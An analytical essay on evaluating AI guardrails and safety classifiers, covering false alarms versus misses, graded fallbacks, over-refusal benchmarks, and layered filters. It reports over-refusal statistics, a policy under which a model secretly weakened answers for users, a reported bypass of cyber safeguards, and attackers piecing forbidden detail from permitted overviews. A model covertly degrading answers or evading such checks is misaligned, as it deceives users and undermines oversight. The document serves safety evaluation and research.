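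A hidden safeguard is harder for a rival to notice and work around, but it makes each false alarm much more harmful. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request or try another model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it. The damage to trust is also greater than the 0.03% suggests, because an AI developer who can't tell which answers Anthropic has weakened has reason to doubt all of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and the critics included safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic.

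Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. According to the system card's changelog for 11 June, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model, like the fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but would have preferred no restriction at all. Making a response visible makes a false alarm less harmful, but it doesn't address objections to the trigger condition itself.

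### How Anthropic changed the classifiers

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

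By Anthropic's account, the change improved security only slightly. In its tests, Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so programmers got more false alarms from a change that guarded against something the fallback model could already do. The change may still have helped settle the dispute with the government.

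Anthropic also explained that it sets its classifiers to act on some requests it knows are probably benign. It calls this range a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This reasoning fits the example above, where a milder response justifies acting at a lower level of risk.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules about permitted uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. If the new classifier still caught everything the old one had rightly caught, and traffic was unchanged, then at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were on questions Anthropic now considers acceptable. The inference fails if the figure covers only benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, as the company's September announcement describes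 it. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop comes from a policy change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them. An activation on such a search used to count as a hit and would now be a false alarm. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

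Even a gentle response can make customers less willing to use a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic is building verified access for people whose work keeps triggering the classifiers. Its Cyber Verification Program gives security staff access to some models with looser safeguards, and a similar programme for life scientists has enrolled its first participants. Vetting lowers the share of harmful requests in the traffic, which has the same effect on the threshold as judging a miss to be less serious. Anthropic can therefore set looser limits for vetted users without changing how serious it considers either error. Only users who are admitted benefit. When version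 5.1 launched, Anthropic offered the less restricted form of the model, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of US organisations.

### Scoring the action and the response separately

The three-way score counts a rerouted question and a blocked one as the same error, but a second step can separate them. The tester first records whether the guardrail acted and whether it should have, which gives the usual verdict. If it acted, the tester then records whether the response was too weak, proportionate or too strong. This requires test labels that specify an acceptable response as well as a trigger.

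| Case | Response the policy calls for | What the system did | Step one | Step two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cancer question to Fable 5 | Normal answer | Passed it to Opus 4.8 and told the user | Over-fired | Slightly too strong |
| Technical fireworks question to GPT-5 | General guidance without figures | Gave that guidance | Fired | Proportionate |
| Request to Fable 5 at launch for help training a rival model | Fallback that the user can see | Weakened the answer secretly | Fired | Not proportionate |

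If the cancer question had come through the programming interface, the verdict would be the same but the second score would be much worse, because the default there was to block. The verdict also depends on the policy being aimed at dangerous biology. If the policy was to reroute most biology questions, as it was at launch, the classifier fired correctly and the complaint belongs entirely in step two.

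The fireworks question shows why testers need both steps. o3 was silent on the technical wording, because it gave the figures. It fired on the blunter wording, but its one-sentence refusal was too strong if the policy allowed general guidance. GPT-5's answer passes both steps.

The third case is harder to place on a scale from weak to strong. The weakened answer gave the user more than a block would have, but because the weakening was hidden, the user didn't know to look elsewhere. A tester should separately record whether the user could see the intervention.

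A report should give the results of the two steps separately. An evaluator might write that a guardrail over-fired 998 times, rerouting 900 messages and blocking 98. Counting each rerouted message as a fifth of a false alarm would give a total of 278, but readers couldn't tell from that total how many people the guardrail affected or who decided that a weaker answer is a fifth as bad as a block.

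### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse-scanning systems had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that the company had banned it. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities".

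OpenAI staff debated whether to contact the police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), but the company decided against it. Its referral rule required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that OpenAI had found no credible or imminent planning. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

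A three-way score of the detector would record a success, because the system flagged an account that broke the rules and OpenAI banned it. The disputed decision, whether to refer the case to police, came afterwards, and a ban could protect nobody outside ChatGPT. Each possible response therefore needs its own score. The ban counts as fired, and the police referral counts as correctly silent under OpenAI's rule in June 2025, if staff applied the rule properly. Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI said it had since changed its rules and would have referred the content to police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). Under the changed rules, the missing referral counts as a miss.

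OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted a national standard for when AI companies must report a flagged user (Fortune, 2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, blamed Parliament for not setting legal rules on what companies must do when their systems detect danger.

The deaths make a referral look right in hindsight, but a referral rule applies to every flagged account, including those of people who write violent fiction or say things they don't mean. A police visit to a harmless person does far more damage than a blocked message, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for a referral than for a ban. To judge whether OpenAI's old rule required too much evidence, we would need to know how many similar accounts it had banned and what their users went on to do. It is also uncertain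 whether the police could have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had called them eight months earlier.

### What graded responses can hide

Critics can object that graded responses are harder to score than a block. Two testers can usually agree that a filter blocked a message, but may disagree about whether a partial answer left out enough. Yuan and colleagues concede that even a user's intent can be subjective, and that their automatic grader sometimes labelled arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

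Testing can also reduce extra categories to two. In *BanglaVeilGuard*, Hassan and Hossain (2026) built a guardrail that can refuse, review or allow a prompt in Bangla. It selects "review" when the prompt's unsafe score is too low for a refusal but the classifier has low confidence in the label it assigned. In their tests, however, "review" kept the prompt from the model just as "refuse" did, and the user got a fixed refusal or a request for clarification. Their scoring also treated a redirection to safer help like a flat refusal, counting it as correct on an unsafe prompt and as over-refusal on a harmless one.

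Fallbacks also complicate outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A low score could then reflect the classifier, the weaker model or Fable 5 itself. According to Anthropic's developer guide, its API labels both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals as a "refusal", but another field names the classifier responsible. Testers who log both fields can complete the first scoring step from the log, but the second requires reading the answer.

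A gentle response can hide over-firing because fewer people complain about it. Someone who gets a decent answer from Opus 4.8 may never report that the question was harmless, and an operator who tracks complaints or refusals will see an improvement even if the classifier is making more mistakes. Visible notices reduce this risk if the operator counts every fallback and has people check a sample.

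Partial answers may also release harmful detail that a refusal would have withheld. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably of low severity. They also describe how attackers start with a general discussion and push the model towards materials, quantities and working code. Someone could collect several permitted overviews this way and combine them into something the policy forbids. A tester who scores each answer separately might pass all of them, so a fair test of partial answers has to score the whole conversation.

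## Whether fewer misses must mean more false alarms

In the running example, a stricter setting caught 12 more harmful messages and raised 1,996 more false alarms. An operator who only moves the threshold of an existing filter can't avoid some trade-off of this kind. But a filter that separates harmful messages from harmless ones more accurately can reduce both errors at once. People who argue about whether safety conflicts with usefulness often confuse moving the threshold with improving the filter.

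### The ROC curve

Lowering a filter's threshold can only add activations, so recall and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same. The ROC curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from the bottom left, where the filter never acts, to the top right, where it acts on everything.

The example's two settings are points on the same curve. The original setting has a false-alarm rate of 1% and recall of 90%, and the stricter one has 3% and 96%. A filter that flagged messages at random would lie on the diagonal, where recall equals the false-alarm rate, and a perfect filter would reach the top left corner. A point's height above the diagonal is recall minus the false-alarm rate, the measure Peirce proposed for scoring tornado forecasts.

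A better filter has a higher curve. Suppose the developers retrain the example filter and it now has 94% recall with a 0.5% false-alarm rate. It misses 12 messages instead of 20 and over-fires on 499 instead of 998. No threshold on the old filter could do this, because its recall was 90% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and can't be higher at 0.5%. So if a new version makes fewer errors of both kinds on the same messages, it must be better at distinguishing messages that should trigger it from those that shouldn't. If one error rate falls and the other rises, the two points alone don't show whether the developers improved the filter or only moved its threshold.

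Even the best possible filter has to trade misses against false alarms, because some messages are ambiguous. If ten people ask the same question about overdoses and one of them plans to use the answer to do harm, a filter that reads only the question must either miss that person or wrongly block the other nine. It could do better with more information, such as proof that a user is a nurse or the text of the model's answer.

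### Web filters at three settings

The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, tested this trade-off in 2002 by running web filters from six companies at three levels of strictness. According to PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002), the filters blocked 1.4% of health sites at the least restrictive level, about 5% at the intermediate level and 24% at the most restrictive. The strictness level made more difference than the choice of product.

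The last step up in strictness added 19 percentage points to the share of health sites blocked. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) found that the stricter levels brought only a minimal increase in blocked pornography. This is the flat part of an ROC curve, towards the right, where a small gain in recall brings many more false alarms. A library that moved from the strictest level to the loosest would have let through slightly more pornography and restored access to more than a fifth of the health sites.

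The three levels may have differed in more than their thresholds. If the strictest level also banned more topics, as Slack's "Maximum" setting does, some of its blocks on health sites were correct activations under a broader policy.

### Models that refuse more of everything

Chatbots are harder to test this way because their refusals often come from training, and an outside tester has no threshold to adjust. Researchers compare different models instead. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a request for Harry Potter's criminal history, and about 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. By 2024 the test had become too easy for some models. Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of the safe prompts properly.

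Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had a lightly safeguarded model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one as several harmless prompts on a similar subject. A panel of three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. This gave 80,000 safe prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models had refused. The test also has 600 toxic prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

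Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard safe prompts. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 means they agree exactly. Claude models refused the most of both kinds, while Mistral models accepted most prompts. Cui and colleagues call this a crucial trade-off and say that most models achieve safety but over-refuse in doing so.

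The correlation is evidence that models with fewer misses tend to have more false alarms, but it doesn't prove that they must. Each model is a single point, and the correlation could come entirely from how cautious developers chose to make their models. If five models were equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and differed only in how readily they refused, the correlation would be exactly 1, yet a sixth model trained on better data could still beat all five on both errors. Any rank correlation below 1 also means that, in some pairs of models, one refuses more toxic prompts and fewer safe ones than the other.

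The way Cui and colleagues made the hard set may have strengthened the correlation. They estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the panel, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, could still be harmful. Careful models are likely to refuse those prompts. Because the hard set was chosen from prompts that several models refused, it would tend to include the harmful ones unless a later check removed them. Refusing a harmful prompt would then count against a careful model.

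Cui and colleagues also found that newer models generally refuse fewer safe prompts than their predecessors. Some of these models had only become less cautious. Later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, refused fewer safe prompts but also fewer toxic ones, which is what a looser threshold would produce.

The pattern also appears in newer models. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates fresh test prompts and covers models as recent as Gemini 3, reports a correlation of 0.836 between safety and over-refusal. Its over-refusal scores agreed well with OR-Bench's but had a weak negative correlation with XSTest's, so a model that looks overcautious on one test may not on another.

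### HaloGuard's matched pairs

A stronger test is to change one guard's training and measure its misses and false alarms before and after. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) did this in *HaloGuard 2.0* with a small guard from their company, Astroware AI. As a chatbot writes an answer, the guard estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. If the guard fires, the operator's software can stop the answer.

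They tested the guard on 332 matched pairs. Each pair had one prompt and two answers to it, one that became harmful partway through and a twin that stayed safe. A guard handled a pair correctly only if it fired on the harmful answer and left the safe one alone. Their first version, the base guard, managed this in just 13.9% of pairs. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Acted on the safe answer | Did not act on the safe answer |
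|---|---|---|
| Acted on the harmful answer | 152 pairs (45.8%) | 46 pairs (13.9%) |
| Did not act on the harmful answer | 0 pairs | 134 pairs (40.4%) |

In the same table, the base guard acted on 198 of the 332 harmful answers, a recall of just under 60%, and on 152 of the 332 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 45.8%. Recall minus the false-alarm rate is 13.9 percentage points, which matches the share of pairs it handled correctly because it never acted on only the safe answer in a pair.

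Those rates alone would describe a mediocre guard, but the pairs also suggest that the base guard was mostly judging the prompt the two answers shared. It gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of pairs and never acted on only the safe one. A guard with the same two rates but independent errors on the two answers would have acted on only the safe answer in about 61 pairs.

Lenin and colleagues argue that a guard that read the answers would get at least some pairs backwards. But a very good guard would get nearly all the pairs right and none backwards. The timing of the base guard's activations is better evidence. When it fired on a harmful answer, its median first activation came 40 tokens before the harmful part began. At that point it had seen only the prompt and some harmless text.

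The guard had probably learned this shortcut from its training data. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the first training set, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. Lenin and colleagues explain that a guard can do well on such data by deciding from the prompt, without learning to find where an answer turns harmful. A lower threshold would have caught some of the 134 missed answers without correcting the shortcut, and it would probably have flagged many of their safe twins too.

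### What the corrective training changed

An early attempt to fix the guard made it less strict without making it better. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe, without adding similar unsafe ones. The false-alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points. They concluded that the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

The developers then built a corrective set of 106,043 answers, in which every safe answer was paired with an unsafe one. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt with similar vocabulary and length, but only the unsafe one gave usable help with something harmful. About half of the unsafe answers began with safe text, so that the guard had to process more than the opening. The developers trained a copy of the base guard on this set, then averaged its weights with the original's to make the released version.

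The averaging mattered because the corrected copy did worse than the base guard on standard benchmarks. According to Lenin and colleagues, the copy had stopped relying on the prompt, but its scores were so close together that no single threshold separated safe from unsafe answers as well as before. Averaging spread the scores out again and kept most of the correction.

The table compares the base guard with the released version on six benchmarks, with 12,347 answers in all.

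| Benchmark | False-alarm rate, before | After | Miss rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pooled | 23.0% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 28.5% | 17.7% | 31.2% | 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 26.0% | 18.3% | 32.5% | 19.4% |
| XSTest-Response | 14.1% | 5.4% | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1% | 4.9% | 28.7% | 30.1% |

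Misses and false alarms both fell by more than a third in the pooled results. The two versions use different thresholds, but a new threshold alone can't explain both drops. Only WildGuardTest shows a trade-off, with misses rising slightly while false alarms fell by almost two-thirds.

It is less certain how far the improvement would carry over to other data. The developers built the matched-pair test with the same process that produced the corrective training data, and they acknowledge that the test favours guards trained on that data. Other researchers made the benchmarks, but the developers studied the base guard's mistakes on them to decide what corrective examples to write. They excluded the test items and near-duplicates from training, which prevents memorisation, but the training still targets the benchmarks' particular difficulties. They also chose the thresholds on the benchmarks,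 but this made little difference, since average F1 was 83.3% instead of 83.6% when they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other.

The developers report no matched-pair score for the released guard. An early corrected version handled 88% of pairs correctly, up from 13.9%, but its average F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. For that version, different models had written the safe and unsafe twins, so the guard could have told them apart by writing style. The developers later had the same model write both. The small benchmark gain is a reason not to trust a high pair score alone.

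A second version of the guard, for 17 languages, made more of both errors in Hindi than in English. It missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi, and it over-fired on 4.7% of safe answers in English and 12.8% in Hindi. An operator could choose a different threshold for Hindi, but matching the English results would require a guard that is better at Hindi.

### Firing too early or too late

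A guard that checks an answer as it appears can fire too early, before the text contains any harm, or too late, after the user has read the harmful part. The three-way score doesn't record either error. If the answer does turn harmful, a tester who looks only at the final verdict will count both as hits.

The base guard gained a lot from this. Its median first activation on harmful answers came well before the harm, so at least half of its 198 hits were early. If a tester counted only activations after the harm began, recall would fall from about 60% to at most 30%. Some early activations may still be useful, since stopping an answer before it turns harmful protects people. But when this guard fired early, it had little basis for distinguishing these answers from ones that would stay safe, and it also stopped nearly half of the safe twins.

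The released guard fires when the probability of harm reaches 97.5% on one token, or 70% on two tokens in a row. The first condition lets it catch very short harmful answers, and the second catches harm that builds up gradually. If the developers required a longer run of high scores, the guard would fire less often on phrases that only briefly looked dangerous, but the user would see more of each harmful answer before the guard fired.

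Even when the guard is right, the user can see any harmful text that appears before it activates. Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short stretch of output for the most severe topics, so the guard can stop the answer before the user sees the harmful part. This adds a small delay for everyone.

Better timing also came with somewhat lower overall accuracy. In an earlier round of development, the equal average of the two models scored 47.6% on onset recall, which measures whether the guard catches harm where it starts. The corrected model alone scored 72.6%, but its average F1 was 76.3%, compared with 81.0% for the equal average. The developers released an equal average, which suits an operator who cares most about the final verdict. They say an operator who mainly wants to stop harm early may prefer a version closer to the corrected model.

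### The argument that there is no free lunch

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue that a trade-off is unavoidable. They hypothesize that any attempt to reduce the risk of missed harm must make the system less useful, slower or more prone to false alarms. They tested 22 guardrail set-ups on five sets of ordinary or harmless prompts and five sets of attacks, and reported F1 and response time for each.

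GPT-4o's results fit the hypothesis well. As a guardrail with a more detailed description of the forbidden topics, it scored higher on all five attack collections and lower on all five harmless ones. Its F1 fell from 97.5% to 96.2% on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and rose from 94.0% to 97.2% on the attack collection SAGE. If each collection contains only one kind of prompt, the false-alarm rate on PHTest rose from about 4.9% to 7.3%, while the miss rate on SAGE fell from about 11.3% to 5.5%. Microsoft's Azure filter was extremely lenient, scoring 100% on PHTest and 1% on SAGE, close to the result of a filter that never acts.

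Other rows in the same results contradict the strong form of the hypothesis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, both told to reason step by step, took about eight to nine seconds per prompt. Claude scored higher on all ten collections and was slightly faster on average, so an operator who replaced Mistral with Claude would have gotten better results on both kinds of prompt without losing speed. Enkrypt AI's filter also beat the one from a competitor, Guardrails AI, on all ten collections and ran about seven times as fast, though Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI.

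The results do support the weaker claim that none of the 22 set-ups was best at everything. A team with a poor guardrail can often reduce both misses and false alarms by switching to a better one. Once it has one of the best available, it will usually have to accept more of one error to reduce the other, at least until someone builds a better filter.

Guardrails that write out their reasoning before deciding are slow, as the eight-second delays show, but this delay can also be reduced. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard to compare a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt without writing either one out. It ran about 19 times as fast as the guard it learned from when handling one prompt at a time. On the test sets matching its three training sets, its F1 was 88.0%,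 88.9% and 83.7%, compared with 87.2%, 89.1% and 82.3% for the slower guard. The faster guard was therefore about as accurate overall, though F1 doesn't show which of the two errors changed.

### Verdicts that shift when a system adds documents

A guardrail's balance of errors can also change while its threshold stays the same. Many chatbots look up documents and attach them to the user's question before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how five guardrail models judged questions with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached.

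On 6,795 harmful questions, the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes made a correct verdict wrong. They also changed about 14% of the verdicts on 1,569 safe questions from XSTest and OR-Bench, but only 33% of those changes made a correct verdict wrong. The passages therefore lowered the false-alarm rate and raised the miss rate, much as a higher threshold would. She et al. suggest that the guardrails may associate encyclopedia-style text with safe content.

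A higher threshold, however, can only turn activations off, whereas adding the documents also made the guardrails flag some safe questions they had passed without them. The added text therefore changed how the guardrails ranked the questions, as well as making the guardrails more lenient. An operator who tracked only complaints about blocked questions would see an improvement and might not notice the extra misses.

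The researchers tried telling the guardrails to ignore the documents. This reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five guardrails when they checked questions, but it made a larger share of the changes harmful for four of the five. A simpler precaution is to check the user's question before the system attaches anything to it, and to check the documents separately.

### Combining two filters

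An operator who can't build a better filter may still be able to add a second one. Suppose the example's first filter, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, gets a partner with 80% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate, and the two make their errors independently. If either filter can block a message, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it:

200 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 4 missed

A harmless message passes only when neither filter acts:

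99,800 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 1,492 over-fired

If both filters must agree before a message is blocked, they catch 144 of the 200 harmful messages (200 × 0.90 × 0.80) and miss 56. They over-fire on only about 5 of the 99,800 harmless messages (99,800 × 0.01 × 0.005).

| Set-up | Missed | Over-fired | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 20 | 998 | 15.3% |
| First filter, stricter setting | 8 | 2,994 | 6.0% |
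| Second filter alone | 40 | 499 | 24.3% |
| Either may block | 4 | 1,492 | 11.6% |
| Both must agree | 56 | 5 | 96.6% |

Letting either filter block a message still reduces misses but adds false alarms, about 31 for each extra catch, compared with 166 for the stricter setting. It produces both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the stricter setting because the second filter adds information about each message that a lower threshold doesn't. The best combination still depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

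These numbers depend on the two filters making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if developers trained them on similar data or if both react to the same words. Suppose that 15 of the 20 messages the first filter misses also get past the second, and that 300 harmless messages trigger both. If either filter can block a message, the pair misses 15 and over-fires on 1,197. If both must agree to block, the pair misses 45 and over-fires on 300. The first arrangement no longer misses fewer messages than the stricter setting, and the second raises 60 times as many false alarms as it would if the filters' mistakes were unrelated.

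HaloGuard's base guard shows how two filters can be less independent than they look. Developers often put one guard on the prompt and a second on the answer to catch what the first missed. If the second guard also mostly judges the prompt, it will tend to repeat the first guard's mistakes. Astroware AI does not claim that its own pair of guards avoids this problem, since Lenin and colleagues list testing the two together as future work.

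NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that adding layers reduced missed policy violations, though the detection rates don't show whether false alarms rose. On 215 test interactions with a company chatbot, the system detected 75% of violations with only written instructions to the model. Detection rose to 83% with content moderation, 89.1% when a jailbreak detector was added, and 98.9% with the further addition of a filter that kept the chatbot on its permitted topics. The average response time rose from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds.

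The topic filter caught about 90% of the violations that the other layers missed, probably because it covered a rule they weren't built to enforce. The result is therefore little evidence about giving several filters the same job. NVIDIA gives no false-alarm rate. Each added layer that can block by itself is another source of false alarms, and a company choosing between the four set-ups would need to know how many each one raises.

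### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

Anthropic uses a version of the both-must-agree arrangement in its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological and other such weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

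*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system with two stages. A lightweight classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, which decides whether to block. The first stage can over-fire freely because its false alarms only use some extra compute. In one version, the first stage used about a third as much compute per conversation as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything.

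This differs from the example above, where requiring agreement raised misses from 20 to 56. The second filter in that example missed a fifth of the harmful messages, and a first stage with that miss rate would keep a fifth of them from reaching the better classifier. If the first stage instead catches 99% of harmful messages and the second catches 90%, and their errors are independent, the pair misses about 22 of the 200, only two more than the second stage alone.

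The final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial run and used about 40 times less compute than the single large classifier the researchers started with. That classifier used about 50% more compute than the previous generation's design, so the final system used about 27 times less than the older design. Cunningham and colleagues achieved this reduction with a first stage that reads the internal calculations the chatbot already performs. They found that this kind of detector picks up different signals than a separate classifier does, so combining the two gives better protection than either alone.

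Refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% mean 380 and 50 refusals per 100,000 conversations. Neither figure separates false alarms from correct activations, but if weapons requests are very rare in ordinary traffic, most of the drop must be in false alarms. The researchers also report that the new system protected better than the old one in their tests, which would make it another case of both kinds of error falling. Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, and the two refusal rates come from different samples of traffic.

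Some other recent figures from developers cover only one type of error. OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra on cyber jailbreaks leaves out false alarms, and Anthropic's estimate of fewer cyber interventions with Fable 5.1 leaves out misses. To tell whether a filter has improved or only its threshold has moved, readers need the miss and false-alarm rates of both the old and new versions on the same cases.

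## Who decides what should have triggered the filter

A test can compare two filters only if somebody has correctly labelled which cases should trigger them. Those labels come from a policy, and policies differ between operators, so a filter scored as "silent" or "over-fired" under one policy may not be under another.

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult. In a homework app for children, the filter might have to block any answer about dangerous doses and show a helpline instead. A reference tool for hospital pharmacists might have to answer in full, because its users need to recognise and treat overdoses.

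| What the filter did | Verdict in the children's app | Verdict in the clinical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the question | Fired | Over-fired |
| Passed the question | Silent | Correct silence |

If the filter blocks 40 of 50 test questions like this, its recall is 80% under the children's policy and its false-alarm rate is 80% under the clinical one. A buyer learns very little from either figure without knowing which policy was used to calculate it.

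Policies also leave some cases undecided. If the children's app forbids only "dangerous content", one tester may label the paracetamol question a trigger and another may not. Retraining the filter won't settle their disagreement, because it is about what the policy means.

### Rules a filter was never built for

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested filters against rules written by others. They collected more than 150 published policies, including the rules of social media platforms, professional codes and the EU AI Act, and extracted over 1,000 specific rules. They had language models with weak safety training write texts that broke each rule. A model then made safe texts on the same subjects by changing the unsafe ones just enough to make their intention harmless. The researchers ran 19 filters on the resulting set of more than 100,000 texts.

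Some commercial filters caught almost nothing when tested on rules drawn from the EU AI Act. The table compares those results with the ones for the rules of messaging and posting platforms. The last row adds a hypothetical filter.

| Guardrail | EU AI Act: recall | EU AI Act: F1 | Messaging: recall | Messaging: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text moderation | 0% | 0% | 7.1% | 11.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 1.3% | 2.5% | 12.7% | 20.2% |
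| OpenAI omni moderation | 8.9% | 10.1% | 14.7% | 22.0% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 27.1% | 28.3% | 27.9% | 39.1% |
| IBM Granite Guardian (3B) | 79.3% | 67.9% | 81.6% | 71.1% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 66.7% |

OpenAI's and Microsoft's moderation filters are designed mainly to detect fixed categories such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The EU AI Act rules in the benchmark cover things like subliminal manipulation and biased insurance decisions. If a filter for violent threats passes a request for help with biased insurance pricing, it has missed a violation of the benchmark's policy, but it hasn't missed anything it was designed to detect.

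The operator ends up with forbidden text in both cases, but the remedies differ. A lower threshold might catch the threat but probably won't catch the insurance request, which needs a different or retrained filter. A tester can separate the two kinds of miss by recording, for each one, whether the filter's documentation lists the rule. The same record would help explain why classifiers disagreed about sentences mentioning identity.

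Some of the benchmark's results look like differences in coverage. On cybersecurity rules, OpenAI's older text filter caught 0.4% of violations and its omni filter caught 47%. Across all 19 guardrails, the average F1 on Instagram's rules was 71.5% for hate speech, which most developers plan for, and 27.3% for identity misrepresentation.

On social media rules, the guardrails in the benchmark averaged 70.1% precision and 47.9% recall, and Kang and colleagues infer that guardrails tolerate misses to avoid false alarms. But missing coverage would produce the same pattern. A filter that wasn't trained on a rule will miss most violations of it, even if its developers would have accepted many false alarms to catch them.

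Even the best score on the EU AI Act rules is weak. The researchers generated safe and unsafe texts in pairs, so about half should be unsafe. A filter that flags everything in such a set has an F1 of 66.7%. Only Granite Guardian beat that, by about one percentage point.

The labels depend on models following instructions. A text is labeled unsafe because the model that wrote it was told to break a rule. If the model wrote something harmless, a filter that correctly let it through would still be scored as having missed a violation.

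### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

A developer can leave disputed cases to the operator instead of choosing one policy. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, did this with Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, which covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or might be judged differently across applications. Operators can treat this content as unsafe by using strict mode, or as safe by using loose mode.

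Suppose the guard labels 100 messages controversial and the operator's policy forbids 60 of them. Strict mode gives 60 correct activations and 40 false alarms. Loose mode gives 60 misses and 40 correct silences. If another operator's policy forbids only 10 of the same messages, strict mode gives 10 correct activations and 90 false alarms. The guard's labels are the same for both operators, so they can only judge which mode is better by their own policies.

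Qwen's own results show how much the choice matters. These are F1 scores for the largest version of the guard, on prompts in English.

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| Average over all seven benchmarks | 86.2% | 86.3% |

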